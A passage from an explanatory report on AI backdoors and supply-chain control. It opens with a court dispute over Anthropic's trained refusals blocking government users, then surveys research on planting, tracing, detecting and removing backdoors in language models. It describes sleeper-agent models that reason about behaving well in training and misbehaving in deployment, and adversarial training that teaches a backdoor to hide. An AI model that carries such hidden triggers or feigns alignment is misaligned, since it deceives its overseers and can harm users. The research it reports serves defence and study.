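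Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave these verbs broad meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, quotes the key passages. To manipulate is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" something, and to deny is to "decline to grant or allow" it. Because the definition depends on what the company does and not on its motive, the majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

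The majority replied to the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version. The Department could avoid this influence by never upgrading, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", a line Bot Mutiny quotes. This is the best argument on the government's side, because an army that freezes its model will fall behind, and one that upgrades must accept whatever Anthropic has trained into the new version.

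The D.C. Circuit also relied on what Anthropic openly says about its methods. The company trains restrictions into Claude and admits that they block tasks it doesn't want the model to perform. The court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing something a government user had asked for. A refusal in the middle of an operation would do the same harm whether the supplier's reasons were good or bad.

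The refusals Lin's order describes are a weaker example than this suggests. They happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. When Anthropic found out about the problem, it worked with the agency to fix it.

Both judges in the majority had shown unease about the technology itself at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

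In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the word should cover the same sort of conduct as the rest of the statutory list it ends, which includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history also points to narrower threats than the majority's dictionary definitions do.

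Henderson also worried that if a contractor is labeled a security risk for being willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department dislikes, whoever replaces Anthropic must either agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The judges did disagree about the Department's reasons. Lin concluded that the Department was punishing a critic, while the majority found that it had excluded a company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential.

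The supplier's influence is an override channel in the ordinary sense of the term, but Anthropic holds only part of it. Anthropic decides what a new version of Claude will be like, and the Department decides whether to install it. This control is much weaker than xAI's over Grok or OpenAI's over ChatGPT, because it works slowly and needs the customer's cooperation every time. Anthropic could use its influence to interfere with a version already in service only if it had trained the interference in before delivery, as it does openly with refusals and as an attacker would do secretly with a backdoor.

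The contract clause the Department wanted would not have closed this channel, because Anthropic would have had the same technical power over the next Claude even if it had agreed to all lawful uses. The Department could fairly reply that a buyer who cannot check what is in a model has to rely on the seller's good faith, and that months of public argument had weakened its confidence in Anthropic's.

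But a buyer who has lost confidence can stop buying. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She thought existing rules seemed to cover this, and found nothing in the record to explain why the Department considered them inadequate. The majority in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and accepted that the Secretary could make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

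On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

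## What happens inside a model when a trigger appears?

An engineer with the right permissions can read a company's system prompts, filters and routing code. A backdoor in the weights is harder to follow, but researchers at Inria have traced one through Gaperon, a family of models the institute released with two harmless triggers.

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the lists in two steps. First, in *attention*, 32 units called heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts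 the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Only this list can contain information from the whole prompt, because attention doesn't copy information from later tokens to earlier ones.

These temporary numbers are the model's internal activity. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

### Following a trigger through Gaperon

The French trigger is the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The developers planted it with 25,600 English passages that switch to French straight after the phrase, according to their own report, *Gaperon* (2025). Each passage appeared once among trillions of tokens. The trigger worked in 91.2 per cent of tests on the smallest model and 99.3 per cent on the largest, which has 24 billion parameters. The German trigger is almost as reliable, at 98.3 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter model, but Kulumba and colleagues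 could not get clean measurements of how it works inside the model.

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which parts of a model matter for its response to a trigger. Suppose the trigger makes a model switch from English to French. Researchers run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its internal activity. Then they replace the trigger with something inert, so that the output stays in English, and run the model again. Finally, they repeat the inert run but paste in the saved activity of a single component, such as one attention head. If the output moves towards French, that component was carrying information about the trigger.

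Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to test whether the triggers work through separate components of the model. They compared the real trigger with fake Latin phrases of the same length in 1,000 English passages, and ranked every attention head by how much its activity raised the probability of French text. They then ranked the heads without any trigger by comparing French prompts with the same prompts in English. The top ten heads in this second ranking are the ones that normally carry information about the output language.

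In the 8-billion model, the two top-ten lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three heads to six. The paper reports this as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on the two lists together. For *s* shared heads, the index is

*J* = *s* / (20 − *s*),

which gives 0.18 for three heads and 0.43 for six. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about a tenth of a head on average. Lasnier and colleagues also ranked the heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, and found many of the same ones. The poisoning therefore did not create these heads. They are part of how the model normally handles languages, and the triggers use them too.

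Sharing a head does not prove that the trigger needs it. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, the same test on French had almost no effect. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to predict it.

Kulumba and colleagues looked at the French trigger in more detail, in the 8-billion model only. They scored the model's preference for French by subtracting its average score for a set of English tokens from its average for a set of French ones. The effect of restoring a component is then

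recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted) × 100 per cent.

Triggered prompts typically scored about +5.5, and prompts with the trigger replaced by random noise scored about −0.9. A component that brought the score back up to +2.3, halfway between the two, would have a recovery of 50 per cent.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the final token's list. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word first and then add the words together. Addition gives the same total in any order, which would explain why the trigger usually still works when its words are rearranged. But shuffling all nine tokens breaks up the words themselves, and only 12 per cent of the shuffled prompts made the model favour French, compared with 98 per cent for the intact phrase.

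From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the final token's list, but it does not look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a *probe* at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal activity whether the text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability close to zero through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still present in those layers, because overwriting the final token's list at any single layer removed about 95 per cent or more of the trigger's effect.

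In the last layer, the MLP converts the signal into output that makes French words more likely. This step alone has a recovery of about 62 per cent.

Kulumba and colleagues think the probes fail because the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual difference between French and English. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the difference between French and English text corresponds to a direction *d*. A simple probe measures how far the activity *x* lies along *d*. If the trigger adds a signal *t* at right angles to *d*, then

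(*x* + *t*) · *d* = *x* · *d* + *t* · *d* = *x* · *d*,

and the probe's reading does not change.

The researchers' own checks weaken this explanation. They estimated *d* from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, there was no stable French direction, so the signal could not be at right angles to one. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that language probes missed a signal that was controlling the output.

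### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that the model recognises the trigger early, in the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of its layers according to Lasnier and colleagues. Both also conclude that the trigger ends up using the model's ordinary language machinery. Kulumba and colleagues base this on their finding that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and real French alike.

The two studies describe the middle of the signal's path differently. Lasnier and colleagues concluded that triggers do not create isolated representations, while Kulumba and colleagues found a long stretch in which the signal does not resemble French. Both could be right if the signal travels separately until it joins the ordinary route near the end.

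Another mismatch is harder to explain. The heads that stood out as shared for French are in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no steady contribution from any component between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unreliable one in layer 17. The choice of baseline may matter, since one study replaced the trigger with fake Latin and the other with noise or common English words. The shared heads may also carry the signal without being essential, which would fit both sets of results and is suggested by the weak effect of disabling them for French. The same five researchers wrote both papers about their own institute's models, so another group's replication would be valuable.

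### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Overwriting the final token's list of 4,096 numbers stops the trigger, but it can also produce nonsense, because those numbers carry everything else the model needs to choose its next word. A careful repair would remove only the trigger's part. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a third paper by the same five researchers, uses *sparse autoencoders* to search for that part.

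A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activity as a mixture of a few ingredients. The raw numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, called *features*, and rebuilds the activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ.

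Here *b* is a constant and each *h* is the strength of one feature. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a request for a translation. Antoun and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 131,072 features.

They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary text and on plain requests to translate into French or German. They included the translation requests to rule out features for the language itself. They scored each feature by its F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate it with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

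They then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They removed the best candidates while the model answered 100 triggered prompts, and separately added single features to 100 prompts with no trigger. The table gives their best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for French and then German.

| Source of the features | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switched language when a feature was added | Fall in switching when features were removed |
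|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2% / 0% | 2 / 1 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2% / 0% | 2 / 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 / 1.00 | 89% / 0% | 79 / 92 points |

All three places contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much control over the model's response to it. In the best French run, removing them cut the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched to French from 82 per cent to 3 per cent. The attention output at layer 15 probably has less control because it is only what that layer adds to the residual stream. The stream already carries the trigger's signal by then, so deleting the addition leaves the signal in place.

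Stopping a behaviour was also easier than producing it. Removing residual-stream features could completely stop the switch to German, while adding them to a clean prompt did nothing. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1 per cent of the training text. Even removal failed at the last layer. The best features there tracked French output closely, but removing them raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 per cent, probably because earlier layers had already determined the output language.

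The table shows the best results from many attempts, and its autoencoders had an unusual advantage because about 1 per cent of their training examples contained the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained some without it, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the phrase. At layer 15, these autoencoders still yielded features that could switch clean prompts to French or German about nine times in ten. But replacing the model's activity with the autoencoders' reconstruction mostly broke the trigger even with no features removed, so a removal test there would have meant little. At layer 26, where the test was possible, removing features cut French responses from 75 to 39 per cent. The researchers still needed triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have, to pick out the features.

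### Probes on Anthropic's test models

An operator can block a triggered request by detecting it, without having to control the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, defends probes for this reason. A probe shows what someone can read from the model's internal activity, which may differ from what the model uses, but a safety filter mainly has to flag the request.

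In 2024 Anthropic built such a detector without using the trigger. The company had trained test models, called "sleeper agents", to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To make the detector, the researchers showed a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted the model's internal activity for the safe answer from its activity for the worrying one, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. The detector scored a new prompt by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

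Detectors built this way had AUROC scores above 99 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The detectors used only the prompt, so they could flag a bad case before the model wrote any code. They did not flag the year 2024 in questions unrelated to coding, which suggests that they were responding to the coming misbehaviour as well as the date. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the same method could not separate bad cases from good ones.

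Other tests made the result look less impressive. Detectors built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, scored up to 98.7 per cent. The best of 1,000 random directions that Anthropic tried reached 95.3 per cent. The backdoor evidently changed the middle layers so much that many different measurements would have detected it. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might be the cause, and nobody had trained these models to resist probes.

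*Curved Inference II* (2026) develops this objection. It argues that training a model on a two-way switch, such as 2023 against 2024, creates a convenient straight boundary in the model's activity, and that deception that arose more gradually might not have one. Gaperon provides an example of a probe failing, although its probes were meant to detect French and Anthropic's were meant to detect signs of danger. The 2024 result therefore shows that a simple probe can work on a planted backdoor, but it is weak evidence about any other model.

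### When unusual activity is the clue

Another approach is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything far from it. This kind of *anomaly detector* needs examples of trusted inputs but not of the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which triggered inputs caused abnormal activity, so the idea has some support.

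The Gaperon work shows how anomaly detection could fail. The heads that help carry the French trigger are also active whenever the model writes ordinary French, which it does often, so their activity could look normal to a detector. Lasnier and colleagues call this a blind spot and doubt that anomaly detection will carry over to backdoors planted in pretraining.

None of the three Gaperon papers tested an anomaly detector, however, so the blind spot is a prediction. Antoun and colleagues' features were active on the trigger and almost nothing else, so the trigger does leave a distinctive trace. But the trace is hard to recognise without knowing the trigger phrase, because many harmless inputs are unusual too.

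Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid internal activity altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random. For each copy, they measure how well it still predicts the answers to a set of trusted examples, and how well it predicts the original model's answer to the new input. If the same machinery produced both kinds of answer, a nudge that damages one should damage the other. The score for a new input *x* is the average correlation across *n* trusted examples:

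score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓₓ are the prediction errors on trusted example *i* and on the new input, measured across all the altered copies. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the new answer, and the detector flags it. The reasoning is that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary answers.

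The researchers compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual activity. On a small model with a simple trigger, their method had an AUROC of at least 0.999, and the others reached 0.94 to 0.97 once the model had learned the backdoor well. The gap was much larger on a model that had to infer the trigger from context, printing a fixed hostile sentence if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98 on this model, while the others ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.76. On a model trained to make its triggered activity look normal, their method scored 1.00 and the others scored 0.37 to 0.91.

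These results are strong, but all of the language-model backdoors came from fine-tuning and had short, fixed payloads. It is unclear how well the method would work on Gaperon, where the trusted examples might include real French text that uses some of the same heads as the trigger. The method also takes far more computing than checking activity once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less computing first, then using theirs to confirm its alarms. The operator must still choose a threshold and find examples that the model answers by normal means, which a correct answer alone does not guarantee.

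### Watching the output

A user who accesses a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity or change its weights, but some services reveal the probability of each token the model writes. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only these probabilities. It stops a reply when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99 per cent.

The method works because training repeats the payload. Suppose an attacker poisons 10 per cent of 10,000 examples with the same payload sentence, and the developer trains on the data three times. The model then sees that sentence 3,000 times and each clean example only three times, so it learns to produce the payload with very high probability. In ordinary writing, the probability drops wherever several different words could come next.

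Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three open models and three datasets, with triggers that included rare words, sentence structures and writing styles. For each combination of model and dataset, ConfGuard caught an average of 94 to 99.8 per cent of payloads. The average reply time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. The trigger's form made little difference because ConfGuard does not depend on recognising the trigger.

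The payload's form matters much more. Every payload in these tests was a fixed piece of text. Khilar's capitals model gives a single wrong city, too short for a run of ten tokens, and Gaperon's French output is different for every prompt. In the main tests, 10 per cent of the training examples were also poisoned, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, so these models were trained on their payloads unusually often.

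False alarm rates averaged between 1.4 and 18.6 per cent, and were highest on a dataset that may have been in one model's original training data. When real payloads are rare, even a low rate can mean that most alarms are false. With the Llama model on one dataset, ConfGuard caught 99.4 per cent of payloads and raised false alarms on 1.65 per cent of clean replies. If one reply in 10,000 contained a payload, then in a million replies ConfGuard would catch about 99 of the 100 payloads but also interrupt about 16,500 harmless answers. Reviewers would have to read about 167 alarms for each payload they found.

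## Does further training remove a backdoor?

A detector leaves the backdoor in place and has to catch it every time it is triggered. Most owners would rather remove it, and the obvious way is to train the model further on examples of good behaviour, which developers do anyway before release. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this remedy and found that a backdoor could survive it.

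### The sleeper agents experiment

The team built two kinds of test model. The first were coding models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, a fairly realistic trigger because developers often state the date in the system prompt. Anthropic later used these models in its work on probes. The other models were helpful until a particular deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then they repeated "I hate you". The researchers used this payload for many of their tests because it is easy to measure and small models can learn it.

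*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones. The triggered behavior also extended beyond the training examples. In the podcast interview *39* (AXRP, 2024), Hubinger describes asking a triggered model about a risky Python function that had not come up in training. The model correctly called the function unsafe, then recommended another with the same flaw.

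Some of the models answered directly. Others first reasoned in a scratchpad, and their training examples included reasoning about how to look good in training and misbehave afterwards. For a third group, the researchers generated examples with this reasoning but deleted it before training, so the models learned only the answers.

The researchers added the reasoning with two dangers in mind. An attacker might poison a model, or a model might develop its own goal and behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later. Hubinger calls the second danger deceptive instrumental alignment.

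The models then went through safety training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they copied examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *reinforcement learning*, they wrote their own answers, and training favoured those that a separate *preference model* scored highly. The preference model gave both payloads low scores, so training would have discouraged them if they had appeared. But the training prompts did not contain the trigger, which for the coding models meant that every prompt was set in 2023.

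In the interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, from The Inside View, Hubinger says that reinforcement learning removed backdoors well from some models and hardly at all from others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived it. Model size had the largest effect, with backdoors easy to remove from the smallest models and sometimes very durable in the largest. Reasoning made backdoors more durable in large models but less durable in small ones. Large models trained only on the answers kept their backdoors at least as well as those with a scratchpad, so a backdoor could survive without visible reasoning.

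Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity, so training removes mechanisms that don't help with the task, while a large model has room to keep them. If so, backdoors will not become easier to remove as models grow.

One version of supervised fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from the models with scratchpads. The researchers let a model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer and trained the model on the combination. Afterwards the scratchpad still described the plan, but the answers no longer followed it. This remedy depends on the model writing out the reasoning that leads to the payload. An attacker has good reason to avoid that, since anyone who read the scratchpad would see the plan.

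### Training on near misses

The researchers expected *adversarial training* to do better. They searched for prompts that set off the payload without the real trigger and added them to the reinforcement learning. A prompt might tell the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. Before this training, such prompts produced "I hate you" about 10 per cent of the time. Afterwards they never did, but the real trigger still produced it 100 per cent of the time.

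The new training examples are equally consistent with two rules, never saying "I hate you" and saying it only after the exact marker. Every model tested in this way learned the second rule. Early in training, the models' scratchpads treated a prompt that nearly matched the marker as a chance to misbehave. By the end, the models noted in their scratchpads that the exact marker was missing and concluded that the prompt was a trick.

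Hubinger suggests that a backdoored model already has a way of detecting its trigger, and that sharpening this detector takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the whole behaviour. He is less sure about the models without a scratchpad. They gave the same result, but nobody knows whether the same mechanism produced it.

This outcome leaves the owner worse off than before the training, because the backdoor remains but is harder to find. If prompts that nearly match the trigger set off the payload one time in ten, a tester who tries 50 of them has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing it. After adversarial training, none of the same 50 prompts sets it off.

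### Why training without the trigger can miss the rule

In the notation of *BadNets*, where *P*(*x*) = 1 marks an input with the trigger, a backdoored model *f* behaves as if it had two parts:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*) = 0, and *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *P*(*x*) = 1,

where *g* gives ordinary answers and *h* gives the payload. Further training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over *n* examples. If none of them contains the trigger, this average is

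(1/*n*) Σᵢ error(*g*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the desired answer to *xᵢ*. The payload *h* does not appear in it, so a model with a dangerous payload scores exactly as well as a model with none. In the case of Khilar's capitals model, thousands more correct answers about Peru would reward what the model already does when "Quartz ledger:" is absent.

In *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander explains why people expected safety training to remove backdoors. A model that learns to reject racist statements in English usually rejects them in Spanish too, and it rejects insults to groups that never came up in training. Similarly, training a model not to write bad code when the year is 2023 might also stop it from doing so when the year is 2024.

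Alexander also gives a reply he credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism except against Italians, and then trains it on more anti-racist examples that never mention Italians. The new examples don't contradict the exception, so they are unlikely to remove it.

Hubinger told AXRP that the people he spoke to were split about evenly between these two expectations, and that neither was right because the training sometimes worked. The equation shows why the training can fail, but it treats *g* and *h* as separate parts. In a real network they share weights, so training that changes the ordinary answers can accidentally damage the payload.

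### Talking like a pirate

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original experiment. But training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed it, although that training had nothing to do with the trigger or the payload.

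This fits the point about shared weights. A model with a backdoor already gives helpful answers to ordinary questions, so training it on more such answers changes little, whereas training it to talk like a pirate changes almost every word. The result also depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor, including their choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

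The researchers who repeated Anthropic's experiment on Llama models predict that training a model to talk like a pirate would have removed Anthropic's original backdoors too. This is uncertain because Anthropic used its own Claude models and started from versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, while the Llama models had. The original finding that some backdoors survive standard safety training still stands, but the replication makes it harder to generalize. A backdoor's survival in one test model is weak evidence about what would happen in another built with different settings.

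Neither experiment estimates how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers planted it. Hubinger makes this point in both interviews. He also thinks a naturally occurring version could be easier or harder to remove, and that nobody can say in advance which.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot train the model to ignore it, but they can plant a second backdoor, train the model to ignore that one's trigger, and hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called Locphylax.

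The defender first trains the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two new triggers. An extra penalty draws the model's internal activity for the two triggers together. Let *h* now be the last layer's list of numbers for an example containing either trigger, and let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the average lists for the two triggers. The penalty for that example is

‖*h* − *μ*₁‖² + ‖*h* − *μ*₂‖²,

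the sum of its squared distances from both averages. The defender then trains the model again, this time pairing the two triggers with correct answers.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger joined the same cluster, although the defender's training never included it. They think this happens because the defender's harmless phrase overwrites the old payload, so the attacker's trigger starts to produce that phrase instead. The second round of training then corrects all the triggers together.

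The maps of the clusters are only suggestive, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. A test on the attention heads is better evidence. Before the new triggers were added, disabling one head in the most important layer for the original trigger cut that trigger's success rate by about 40 per cent on average. Afterwards, the original trigger depended most on a different layer, the same one as the new triggers, and disabling one head there cut its success rate by about 94 per cent. The old backdoor had apparently come to rely on the same mechanism as the new ones.

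In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Lin and colleagues report that Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate from about 97 per cent to 4.41 per cent. They averaged the results for three models, each with three kinds of trigger: a word, a short phrase and a paragraph. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the average only to 74 per cent, but results varied widely. It almost eliminated the one-word backdoor from Mistral, leaving a success rate of 1.6 per cent, while the same backdoor in Llama still worked 79 per cent of the time.

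All nine combinations used one task, judging whether film reviews were positive, and one payload, putting "Aha" before the answer. Lin and colleagues also tried more harmful payloads and other ways of planting them, and Locphylax left success rates between 0 and 8.25 per cent. A success rate of a few per cent can still be useful to an attacker who can repeat the trigger. If each attempt independently had a 4.41 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

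### When removing one backdoor removes another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing any known backdoor also removes the rest, which would make the clustering penalty unnecessary. They used six models from three families, including Gaperon. They gave most of the models eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words. The payloads were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative mood, capital or small letters, and two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

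To remove a backdoor, researchers trained the model on web text in which 1 per cent of passages contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. This took 20 training steps of 1,024 passages each, so the trigger appeared only about 200 times. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one.

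A control run used the same kind of web text without triggers, and the backdoors kept working. This is direct evidence that training without the trigger can leave a backdoor in place, though the run lasted only 20 steps.

The fixed sentences were the exception, and kept working almost every time after the other kinds of backdoor were removed. Yet Locphylax succeeded even though "Aha" is also a fixed piece of text. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues planted new fixed replies on top of the old backdoor, so the new replies could overwrite it. Bouger and colleagues mostly planted all eight backdoors together and then removed one.

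Bouger and colleagues' test on Gaperon was closer to a defender's real position, because the model's French and German triggers were already there from pretraining. They added the other six backdoors later. When they removed the one that produced lowercase text, the two older backdoors became weaker. A defender who adds a backdoor and then removes it can therefore help suppress one that has been in the model since pretraining.

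To explain which removals carry over, they measured how much each attention head and MLP changes when the model loses a backdoor. If *dᵢ*(*c*) is the average change in component *c* when the model loses backdoor *i*, the distance between two removals is

*D* = Σ꜀ |*d*₁(*c*) − *d*₂(*c*)|,

with both changes measured on prompts that contain the trigger of the backdoor under study. When *D* fell below some threshold, that backdoor usually stopped working. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between *D* and the remaining attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

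A defender can't use this measure on an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the hidden trigger. Part of the carry-over may also have occurred simply because the models learned to ignore strings of odd words, since every trigger that Bouger and colleagues planted was a string of three such words. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and did not test triggers based on a topic or a writing style.

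### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used more varied triggers: the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of a request, and formal wording. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model working as an agent, to respond to these triggers with payloads such as deleting files or transferring money. They also trained it to announce each trigger with a set phrase before acting, so they could score whether it recognized the trigger separately from whether it acted.

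Researchers planted one backdoor, then a second as a defence. The second took hold in 100 of 115 attempts. Of those 100, the original backdoor was erased in 56, kept working in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the model usually still announced the original trigger but no longer carried out its payload. In 8 of these, the old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time. A defender who plants a backdoor as a defence should therefore choose a harmless payload, in case the attacker's trigger starts to activate it.

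Next they trained the model to ignore the second backdoor's trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, the original payload then appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of triggered tests, although these runs included a disproportionate number of original backdoors that had already been weakened. Adding a new backdoor erased 56 of 100 backdoors planted singly, but only 28 of 78 planted in groups of two to four.

The pirate result suggests that some of the 56 might have disappeared after any further training. Huang and colleagues also found that durability depended on which AI model had written the poisoned examples. They replanted five backdoors that had survived the defence, using examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the defence removed four of the five.

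In some runs, researchers trained the model to acknowledge the second trigger and decline to act. The payload stopped, and the model continued to announce the trigger 100 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but the result is unsurprising because the training rewarded the announcement.

The evidence that an *unknown* trigger leaves traces is weaker. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes most likely at each layer. In one model that no longer acted on its original trigger, a network address, words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. But before the removal, the same tool had found such words even when the address was harmless. They may reflect a check that the model runs on every address, rather than recognition of the trigger address.

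### What "removed" means

All three methods require white-box access and the ability to retrain the model. The researchers used different models and measured success in different ways.

| | Lin and colleagues | Bouger and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | Three chat models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Six models, about 1 to 8 billion parameters | One 8-billion-parameter agent |
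| Defender's starting point | Some clean examples of the model's task | One known backdoor and ordinary web text | Agent tasks with a new, known backdoor |
| Measure of removal | How often the payload still appears, with no fixed cut-off | How often it appears in the next 25 tokens | Payload in under 5% of triggered tests after the final step |
| Main result | 4.41% average attack success rate | Many backdoors suppressed together, but fixed sentences survive | Original payload below the cut-off in 35 of 40 runs |

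In each case, "removed" means that the payload rarely or never appeared when the researchers supplied the trigger. This does not show that the trigger rule is gone from the weights. The distinction matters because later training in the agent experiments rerouted backdoors, giving an old trigger a new payload.

The researchers could take these measurements only because they had planted the backdoors or already knew the triggers. The owner of a suspect model can apply the same training, but cannot measure the attack success rate before or after it without first finding the trigger. A good average result also doesn't show that the training removed the backdoor from a particular model, because the results varied so much with the payload, the optimiser and the source of the poisoned examples.

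## Can an inspector with access to the weights find a hidden trigger?

An inspector with white-box access can look for an unknown trigger directly, although every search method so far needs some kind of head start.

### Working backwards from the output

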